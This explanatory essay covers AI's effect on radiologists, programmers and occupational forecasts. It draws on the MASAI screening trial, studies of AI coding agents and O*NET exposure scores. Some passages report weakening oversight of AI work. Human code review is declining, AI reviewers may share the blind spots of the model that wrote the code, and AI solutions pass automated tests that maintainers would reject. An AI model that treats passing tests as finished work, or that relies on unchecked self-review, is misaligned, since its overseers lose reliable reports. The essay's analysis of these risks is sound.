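Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no objection from the other researchers on stage. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images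 from his advice to stop training people. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on how hospitals work and what radiologists do all day.

In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton says he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job in which he only interpreted scans. Hinton also hadn't allowed for cheaper readings leading to more scans. A year earlier, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he had said that he meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That account is a little generous to his original statement, because advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if the rest of their work disappears too, or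 if there is too little of it to need new people.

The American figures since then show no sign that the occupation is disappearing. The table draws on Quiroz-Gutierrez for jobs, pay and caseloads, on AuntMinnie (2026) for training posts, and on IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) for products authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator.

| Measure | Latest figure |
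|---|---|
| Active radiologists | up about 10% in ten years |
| Advertised jobs, May 2026 | 7,469, of which 1,470 had been open for over 60 days |
| Average pay, 2025 | $571,000, up 9% in a year |
| Caseloads | up 25% between 2018 and early 2025 |
| New training posts in diagnostic radiology, 2026 | 1,239, up from 1,129 in 2022 |
| Authorised AI devices, September 2026 | 1,614, about 76% of them in radiology |

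Hospitals filled 98% of those training posts, down slightly from nearly all in 2022. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) also reports a smaller pool of applicants. Training a radiologist takes five or six years, so if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped in the early 2020s, as caseloads were climbing.

The number of authorised products is a poor guide to how much they change radiologists' work. A team at MIT found registered prospective trials for only 0.3% of the radiology tools the FDA had cleared by December 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Studies of how doctors use AI are more informative.

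### Doctors with an AI's answer in front of them

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. One department used AI to look for breast cancer, another to look for lung cancer, and the third to estimate children's bone age. In all three, the AI's result often differed from the doctor's first judgment and came with no explanation, which left the doctor less certain.

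Only the radiologists working on lung cancer regularly used the AI's results in their final judgments. They had developed ways of questioning a result, which let them relate it to their own knowledge. The other two departments had no such practices, and the AI had little influence on their doctors' final decisions. So a hospital could list all three tasks as "AI-assisted" even though the AI regularly informed decisions in only one. The comparison is looser than Barley's, since each department had a different tool and a different medical problem. The researchers studied how doctors reached their judgments but didn't measure whether patients did better.

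In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with an AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history made their assessments more accurate, but the AI's predictions didn't on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the participants.

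The researchers trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated it as separate evidence when it partly came from the same features of the same image. An invented case shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 10% of similar patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in patients who have it, so the odds rise to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. The AI then gives a positive result, which is also three times as common in those patients. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, the odds would be

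$$\frac{1}{9} \times 3 \times 3 = 1$$

or a probability of 50%. But if the AI is responding to the same shadow, its result adds nothing and the answer is still 25%. A radiologist can't easily tell which of these applies from a score on a screen.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a person or the AI alone than to a person helped by the AI. This challenges the expectation that "human plus AI" will keep radiologists employed. However, the experiment may understate what a settled department could achieve, because radiologists in an experiment have little chance to build up the habits that the lung specialists had.

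Checking an AI's output can also take more time than the AI saves. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist and past president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check whether each flag is false. Bainbridge described the same problem with a computer aid for plant operators. Other tools take over a step that nobody needs to repeat. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic helped develop one that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025).

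### MASAI: one reader instead of two

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. The second reader may catch what the first one misses, much as a second pilot can catch a wrong landing speed. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI support.

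In the AI group, the software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but the number of readings fell by 44%.

The size of the saving follows from the reading rule. Two readings of N mammograms make 2N readings. If a share s still gets two, the total is N(1 + s), so

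$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{N(1+s)}{2N} = \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If we ignore any extra discussion of doubtful cases, a 44% saving in readings means that s, the share of mammograms read by a second person, is about 12%. This arrangement can't save more than half the readings, however good the software gets, because a person still reads each mammogram once.

Screening with AI used fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0 with double reading. Finding more isn't automatically a benefit, since some cancers would never have harmed the patient. But most of the extra ones were small, invasive cancers that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites as a sign of real benefit.

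The main test was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% fall that chance could easily explain. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI wasn't more than 20% higher, and AI met that standard because the data were consistent with an increase of at most 18%. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, with the same rate of false alarms. If people monitor automated systems badly, as Bainbridge worried, more cancers should be missed among the low-scoring mammograms, which a single reader checks knowing that the software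 rated the risk as low. The trial found no overall harm of that kind, though it couldn't test what happens to readers' skills after many years of using the software.

People on both sides of the argument about automation can cite MASAI. The researchers changed which mammograms get a second opinion and gave the first reader new information, rather than just replacing one reader with an AI. Hutchins's work would lead one to expect this kind of rearrangement, and it may explain why MASAI succeeded when simply showing radiologists an AI's prediction did not. Because the software both sorted and marked the mammograms, the trial can't show how much the sorting and the marking each contributed.

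But the rearrangement also saved a lot of skilled labour, without anything like AT&T's decades of preparation. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, describes getting started as little more than integrating the software into existing IT systems. As the trial's leader, she has reason to be enthusiastic, but many Swedish regions have already begun using it. Breast radiologists are scarce there, so the time saved may ease the shortage before it leads to any job losses.

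How much labour the same software saves also depends on how many radiologists already read each scan. American hospitals normally have one radiologist read a mammogram, so they have no routine second reading to drop. To save as much as hospitals that use two, they would need the AI to make each reading much faster or to do some readings alone.

### Readings with no doctor

European regulators have approved software to read both chest X-rays and mammograms with no doctor involved. Oxipit's ChestLink won European approval in 2022 to send out reports by itself on chest X-rays it finds entirely healthy. Any that might show a problem go to a radiologist. The Verge Today reports that the British company behold.ai had clearance for a similar system in 2020, but UK regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision.

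In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced the first European certification for an AI that reports a screening mammogram as normal with no radiologist reading it. Vara says that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, but its software is allowed to report only those it classes as clearly normal. Without a radiologist reading every scan, the saving in readings can exceed one half, which was the limit in MASAI. In a hypothetical program where software cleared half of all mammograms alone, two people read the riskiest 12% and one person read the rest, each woman's mammogram would need an average of 0.62 readings instead of two, a saving of 69%.

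Vara attributes the certification less to a better algorithm than to a monitoring system. The system tracks each clinic's equipment, recalls and cancers found, and sends all of that clinic's mammograms back to radiologists if the numbers drift. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had no such independent check. People still have to run the monitoring system and respond to it, but presumably far fewer than would be needed to read the mammograms. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately, because the people who write their guidelines have had no such product to consider. But more than 60% of Germany's organised breast screening already uses Vara's software with radiologists, so the new mode could spread quickly if the guidelines changed.

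American regulators haven't gone as far, but the products are becoming broader. In 2025, as the writer Deena Mousa explained in a post that Gans quotes, most AI models looked for one condition in one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens of them to cover a day's work. That explained well why AI had changed so little, but it is going out of date. Aidoc is developing software that drafts chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). In June 2026 the FDA gave it "breakthrough" status, which speeds up a review without approving the product. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same status for Harrison.ai's report-drafting software in November.

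### Why hospitals still want radiologists

Hinton's own explanation is that demand for scans is elastic, so people get many more when the price falls. Caseloads did rise, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI has helped make scans faster and cheaper. But Americans were also getting older and more had health insurance, so caseloads would probably have grown without AI. The radiologist's fee is also only part of a scan's price, which limits how much cheaper readings can lower it. Elastic demand explains least in screening, because a country like Sweden, which invites women aged 40 to 74, won't invite more of them if each reading costs less.

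Another explanation is that radiologists do much besides reading scans. Mousa puts diagnosis at about a third of their time, with the rest going to overseeing examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, argues that doctors simply spend more time on their other tasks when AI takes over one. That requires somebody to want more of the other tasks and pay for them. Otherwise the hospital needs fewer hours. If reading takes up a share r of the job and AI saves a fraction k of the reading, then keeping the same number of radiologists requires the whole workload to grow by

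$$\frac{1}{1-rk} - 1$$

Suppose AI saved 44% of all reading, as in MASAI. If reading is a third of a radiologist's job, the workload would have to grow by 17% to offset the saving, and caseloads have recently risen by more than that. If AI did all the reading, the workload would have to grow by 50%. A radiologist who only reads scans is much more vulnerable, because the workload would have to grow by 79% to offset even the 44% saving.

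Hinton's student was one such radiologist, and Jeff Chang, who now runs a company that makes AI for radiologists, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a single night shift. Hands-on procedures such as guiding a needle or catheter can't protect everyone either. The share of radiologists who do no such work rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

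Payment rules and liability give hospitals a reason to keep doctors reading scans however good the software is. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician does the final one. It is unclear who would be liable for a diagnosis that an AI missed, and insurers worry that one faulty model could harm many more patients than a careless doctor would. In 2025 Mousa also noted that a company had to seek new approval whenever it retrained a model. These rules are enough to explain why American hospitals haven't replaced radiologists, but hospitals want more of them only because the caseload is growing. Radiologists' high pay may be due as much to the time it takes to train them as to demand.

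Gans calls radiologists a canary that is "well and truly alive", and thinks their survival should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers elsewhere. But the Medicare rule and six years of training have protected radiologists, and call-centre workers have no equivalent of either. Radiology is evidence that a job can survive once a machine can do its best-known task, but it is weaker evidence that other jobs will.

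More scans also mean more work for the technologists who make them. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists, some 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size. O'Donnell and Jones, who run training programmes, worry that AI may be taking over the routine work that beginners learn from, although they give no figures. Data on training posts for American radiologists don't yet show this. Still, Wu argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they know it well enough to see when the machine is wrong. If software clears the plainly normal mammograms, trainees will read fewer of the images that teach them what normal looks like, and training programmes would have to provide those images some other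 way.

In the 2026 interview, Hinton still expected AI to eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones and busy with other things. He said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today. Their prospects probably vary with the kind of work they do. A radiologist who performs procedures and advises other doctors has work that no approved product does, while the prospects of one who only reads screening mammograms in a European programme depend mainly on how soon the guidelines change.

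## Programmers and AI agents that write code

Most software companies don't need anyone's permission to let AI write programs, and they have moved faster than Vara, which needed a regulator's certification before its software could report a mammogram without a radiologist. According to The Decoder, AI generated 75% of Google's new code by 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and developers reviewed it. Google says it is now shifting to AI agents, which can find the right files, edit them and run tests without a person directing each step.

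AI agents help programmers write more code, but researchers who followed the extra code through the later steps found that a lot of it hasn't become extra software that people use. A forecaster who thought writing code was a programmer's main task would expect companies either to produce far more software or to need far fewer programmers.

### How a change reaches users

Suppose the bakery has an app for ordering bread, and customers ask for a way to change their collection time. Someone writes the request in a shared list of tickets, also called issues. The team decides how the feature should work, including how late a customer can make a change. A programmer edits a copy of the code, saves each batch of related edits as a "commit" with a short description, and runs automated tests. The programmer then opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the change. A reviewer reads it,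 perhaps asks for corrections, and merges it into the main version. Later the team packages the merged changes into a release that customers can install. If the feature causes trouble, someone has to find the fault and either fix it or revert (undo) the change.

A feature that lets a bakery's customers change the day of an order might take only twenty lines of code. But the bakery prints its baking list at five each morning, so a customer who moves a Friday order to Thursday at six on Thursday morning will find no loaf. Tests that only check that the app saves the new day won't catch this. The team may have mentioned the baking list in an old ticket or a three-year-old commit message, or perhaps only a colleague who once handled the complaints remembers it.

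The code, its history, the tickets, the tests and the colleagues make up a functional system much like the ones Hutchins studied. OpenAI saw this when it examined AI coding benchmarks that use tickets and pull requests from open-source projects. People had written these to work with one another, "often through long back-and-forths", so the problem description, the final code and the tests don't always form a self-contained task.

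The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought programmers could never write down the most important part of what they know. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that a program exists in its team's understanding of it, which he called a theory. Programmers who have the theory can explain why the program is the way it is and see how to fit a new demand into it. His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. One group had written the compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the full code, detailed notes on the design and advice from the first group. Even so, it kept proposing patches that ignored features the notes explained at length and that would have spoiled the design. The first group saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later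 took over the compiler without that advice, and over the years their additions made the original structure useless.

One compiler is weak evidence for a general theory, but it raises the question of where knowledge of a program is held, which matters for AI. Naur placed it in programmers' heads, whereas Hutchins would also look for it in the records and tools. If Naur is right, an agent that reads every file will still lack what it needs to change an old program well. If much of the knowledge is in the records, an agent has an advantage over a new programmer, because it can read ten years of tickets in an afternoon.

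### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling programmers' output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests and did not limit the use of its AI coding tools. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

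To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared developers who started using it with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities that did and didn't get dial telephones. Their main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once. It may also have come from AI, for example through better models or AI reviewers, but the researchers couldn't confirm this from the data. Even the figure of 1.5 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The increase wasn't just a result of people splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

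The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company used AI for much of the extra reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

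The percentages don't show how much the amounts changed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. The number that received a written comment from a reviewer therefore rose from about 39 to 65, so people did more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This is the study's most reassuring result, but it covers only faults that somebody notices fairly soon. A design that slowly becomes harder to change, like that of Naur's compiler, could go years without a revert. Storey recently named this kind of problem "cognitive debt", a term cited by He and colleagues, which builds up as developers lose their understanding of the code.

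Their results for older code are the study's closest thing to a test of Naur's view. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Older programs have had more time to accumulate decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down, so the smaller increase fits Naur's view. But the older projects also used older technology, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

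This company was unusually keen on AI, but human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on code with no trace of AI. Some of the code with no trace of AI probably came from AI too, since developers often submit an AI's work under their own names, but reviewers may also be reading everything less closely.

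### What reviewers do now

Reviewers increasingly use AI to review code that other people's AI has written. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments that they then checked, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own. A quarter used it to decide which parts of a change to focus on. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests may have pushed developers towards AI review.

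Some of these operations hardly existed a few years ago. When an AI posts a comment on a pull request, for example, 89% of developers check whether the comment is valid. One interviewee would look at the code a comment referred to and reach his own conclusion, or ask the AI follow-up questions. The lung radiologists similarly questioned an AI's result before using it. But surveys and interviews only capture habits that people are aware of, and Hutchins's pilots couldn't easily explain why they disliked speed tapes.

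The MASAI trial also saved radiologists' time by using AI to decide where they should look. The trial compared AI support with ordinary double reading, but the software company had no comparison group because it introduced AI reviewers for everyone at about the same time. An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both are the same model. The Royal Majesty's autopilot had a similar problem when it checked the ship's position against an estimate based on that same position.

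### From code to software that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the extra code through to the app stores. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; later agents, which edit files while the programmer watches; and the newest agents, which work alone and submit pull requests. The table shows output about five to seven months after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the tool.

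| Output | Autocomplete | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

AI tends to write wordy code, which inflates the number of lines, but wordiness can't explain why commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by complementarity. Each step combines the output of the step before with people's effort, and extra code is worth little if nobody has time to review, combine and release it. When they fitted a simple model to the autocomplete results, they found that if the previous step produces A times as much and people's effort stays the same, the next step's output is multiplied by

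$$\left(0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the amount of code therefore raises output at the next step by about 43%. As A grows without limit, the first term vanishes and the multiple approaches 1.59, so more code can never raise that output by more than 59%. The model is very simplified, and in reality programmers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing. It also underestimated how many files, commits and pull requests developers would produce with agents, because agents do some of the work at those steps too.

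Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Total downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions didn't rise either. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to look for apps than before. Much of the software that companies write for their own use never reaches an app store, so these figures can't show whether that software has become more useful.

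Anthropic has also reported a large increase in code, with its contributors merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to work out what this means for research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives

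$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

so each researcher gets 2.8 times as much done. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If the new code is also nearly twice as wordy, the figure falls to around 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Even on his estimate, though, the gain in research is less than a third of the gain in code, yet still large enough to affect how many researchers a company needs.

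### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

People who doubt that AI speeds up programming often cite an experiment that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

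That result is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with better tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group and 4% less for the newcomers, although both margins of error included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged participation.

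Timing individual tasks had become harder too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long either job took. Others had started choosing different kinds of work, or said that the quality of the finished work depended on whether they could use AI. One would expect this from Hutchins's argument. An experiment that compares the same task with and without a machine works best when the machine doesn't change the rest of the work, which was no longer true of AI agents by late 2025.

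### Code that passes the tests

Developers of AI models often measure coding ability with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. An automated grader passes or fails each solution by running tests on it. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions from three of these projects without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore scored the AI relative to that 68%, so a model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

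Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The maintainers were applying knowledge that the tests left out, as Naur would expect. However, the AI had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the problems. If so, maintainers can write down a good part of what they know.

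The newest model in that comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a more recent benchmark that holds AI directly to the maintainers' standard. Maintainers chose the tasks, and the agent has to infer what they want from less detailed instructions. When Cognition published the benchmark in June 2026, the best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, and several stronger models have come out since. Cognition sells coding agents, so it has an interest in how people measure them, but low scores across the whole field don't obviously promote its products.

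### Whether the remaining steps come next

Even if all of this is true, specifying, reviewing and coordinating may just be the next operations AI will take over, and there is good evidence for that view. Autocomplete helped only with writing lines of code, while the newest agents also create commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues observe that the bottleneck has moved further along the chain with each generation of tools, and they expect that the gap between coding and releases may narrow. AI can take over such work quickly. At the company that doubled its output, easier coding created a great deal of new reviewing, as Hutchins's argument would suggest, but within months AI was reviewing more of the pull requests than people were. By the end of the study, the company had begun approving some changes automatically.

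Google DeepMind said in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true, since people who steer agents may get much more done than people who write the code themselves. The 88% figure is also a poor measure of human labour, because it counts a change that needed one sentence of instruction the same as one that a programmer half rewrote.

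Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its own staff progress. Beginners are given specific tasks, such as fixing a broken button, more experienced people are given goals, such as finding out why a network slows down, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. AI has been taking over this work, starting with the beginners' tasks. Programmers have traditionally learned to review code by writing it, just as the Palau's plotters started by taking bearings, so companies may later run short of reviewers, although they will need fewer if AI reviewers keep improving. Employment data on young programmers can show whether companies are hiring fewer of them, but not whether those companies will later need the people they didn't hire.

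Deciding what a program should do is harder to hand over to an agent, because it depends on what somebody wants. The bakery's owner has to choose whether customers can change an order after the baking list is printed. At present a programmer might raise the question with her because he remembers the list. An agent could ask her too, if it found the list mentioned in an old ticket or if somebody told it about the list. She would still make the decision, but she might not need a programmer's help.

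## Official task lists and the forecasts built on them

Demirer and colleagues could follow code from when a programmer wrote it to its release in an app store because GitHub and the app stores keep records. No such records exist for the work of most nurses, cooks or clerks, so economists who want to forecast AI's effect on the whole labour market usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people do in each occupation.

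### What the database contains

Version 30.2 of O*NET's *Task Statements* covers 923 occupations and has 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation. Each task is a sentence. One entry for survey researchers begins "Conduct surveys and collect data" and then lists methods such as interviews and questionnaires. The same row marks the task as core rather than supplemental and shows that 26 people responded about it.

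The department updates the entries partly through surveys. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) says that respondents receive a list of tasks already associated with their occupation and rate how important each one is in their present job. It adds that governments build such databases mainly for people who are looking for work or planning a career. Twenty sentences are probably enough for that purpose, since a student considering survey research as a career doesn't need to know who in the office catches whose mistakes.

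Research on AI and jobs now relies heavily on the task descriptions in the O*NET database. In _Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System_, Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026) reviewed 19 studies in depth and found that 16 used the database.

### Scoring a bakery assistant

The forecaster next scores each listed task by what AI could do with it. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, first released in 2023. People and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. *Who Counts as Exposed?* sets out the four possible labels. A task gets E0 if a language model couldn't meet this standard, E1 if a general-purpose model could meet it unaided, E2 if the model would need extra software, and E3 if it would need to understand images. E0 counts as 0, E1 as 1, and E2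 and E3 usually as one half.

Here is how that might work for the bakery's assistant. All the tasks, labels and shares of time are invented.

| Listed task | Share of time | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves customers at the counter | 45% | E0 | 0 |
| Bakes bread and fills the shelves | 25% | E0 | 0 |
| Answers orders and questions by email | 20% | E1 | 1 |
| Reorders flour and other stock | 10% | E2 | 0.5 |

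Her occupation's exposure is the average of the scores, weighted by time:

$$0.45 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.20 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses the plain average of an occupation's task scores rather than weighting them by time. This method would give the assistant 0.375. Average scores for broad occupational groups range from 0.069 for construction and extraction to 0.741 for computer and mathematical work.

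If the forecaster counts every occupation that scores at least 0.3 as exposed, all the country's bakery assistants are exposed under the plain average and none are under the weighted average. They become exposed again if reordering stock counts as 1, because the weighted average rises to 0.30. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that no data can settle how much an E2 task should count, since the number expresses how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet. In that paper's own index, the choice determines whether more or fewer workers are exposed than Eloundou and colleagues' scores imply.

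Eloundou and colleagues' best-known results use cut-offs of this kind. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) quotes them as finding that 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and 19% could have half. Tomlinson and colleagues built their own scores from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. The number of workers they counted as affected depended heavily on how often an activity had to appear in the conversations to be included. They consider the scores more meaningful for comparing occupations than for counting workers.

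### From a score to a number of jobs

An exposure of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of bakery assistants will lose their jobs, or even that AI could save a quarter of an assistant's time. If email takes a fifth of her day and a language model halves that time, which is just enough for the E1 label, she saves a tenth of her day. A tool that answered all the emails without her would get the same label. Similarly, Eloundou and colleagues' score of 48% for general paediatricians is not a prediction that half of them will lose their jobs.

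*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes those scores as measuring what a language model of early 2023 could feasibly do on tasks in an American database, where a person can check the result. Eloundou and colleagues discussed these limits in their paper, but people who reuse the scores don't always repeat them. The age of the scores now matters a great deal, because the raters weren't considering AI agents that work through a task by themselves.

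Turning exposure scores into job forecasts takes either an economic model or a lot of judgement about each occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics mostly relies on judgement. Its *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections* describes how it used published exposure scores to identify the occupations that AI seemed most likely to affect, and combined the scores with other research. In August 2026 the bureau also released its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. According to TechInformed, it warns that the categories don't distinguish automating a worker's tasks from helping with them, and that they aren't employment forecasts.

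The bureau doesn't always forecast slower growth for more exposed occupations. It expects computers to handle more of the work of customer service representatives. But it also expects computer and mathematical occupations, the most exposed group in the averages above, to grow by 7% between 2025 and 2035, compared with almost 4% for all occupations. It attributes this partly to demand for AI systems. Much of a forecast therefore comes from assumptions made after the exposure scoring.

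### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

The most famous forecast of this type, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, first circulated in 2013, before today's language models. Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, using nine O*NET ratings of qualities such as manual dexterity and persuasion. They concluded that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They counted a job as high risk if its occupation had a probability of automation above 70%.

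In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation. They started from Frey and Osborne's results but used an international survey in which workers reported what they did, so they could estimate a risk for each worker. Many people in occupations classed as high-risk did things that were hard for machines to do, such as working in groups or dealing with customers.

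A hypothetical example shows how this can change the total. Of 100 clerks, 60 enter figures all day and have a 90% risk of automation. The other 40 also look after clients and have a 45% risk. The average is 72%, so a forecaster who scores the whole occupation and sets the high-risk threshold at 70% counts all 100 clerks as high-risk. A forecaster who scores each clerk separately counts 60. The correction can also raise the total. If only 30 clerks entered figures all day and the other 70 had a 50% risk, the average would be 62%. The first forecaster would count nobody and the second would count 30.

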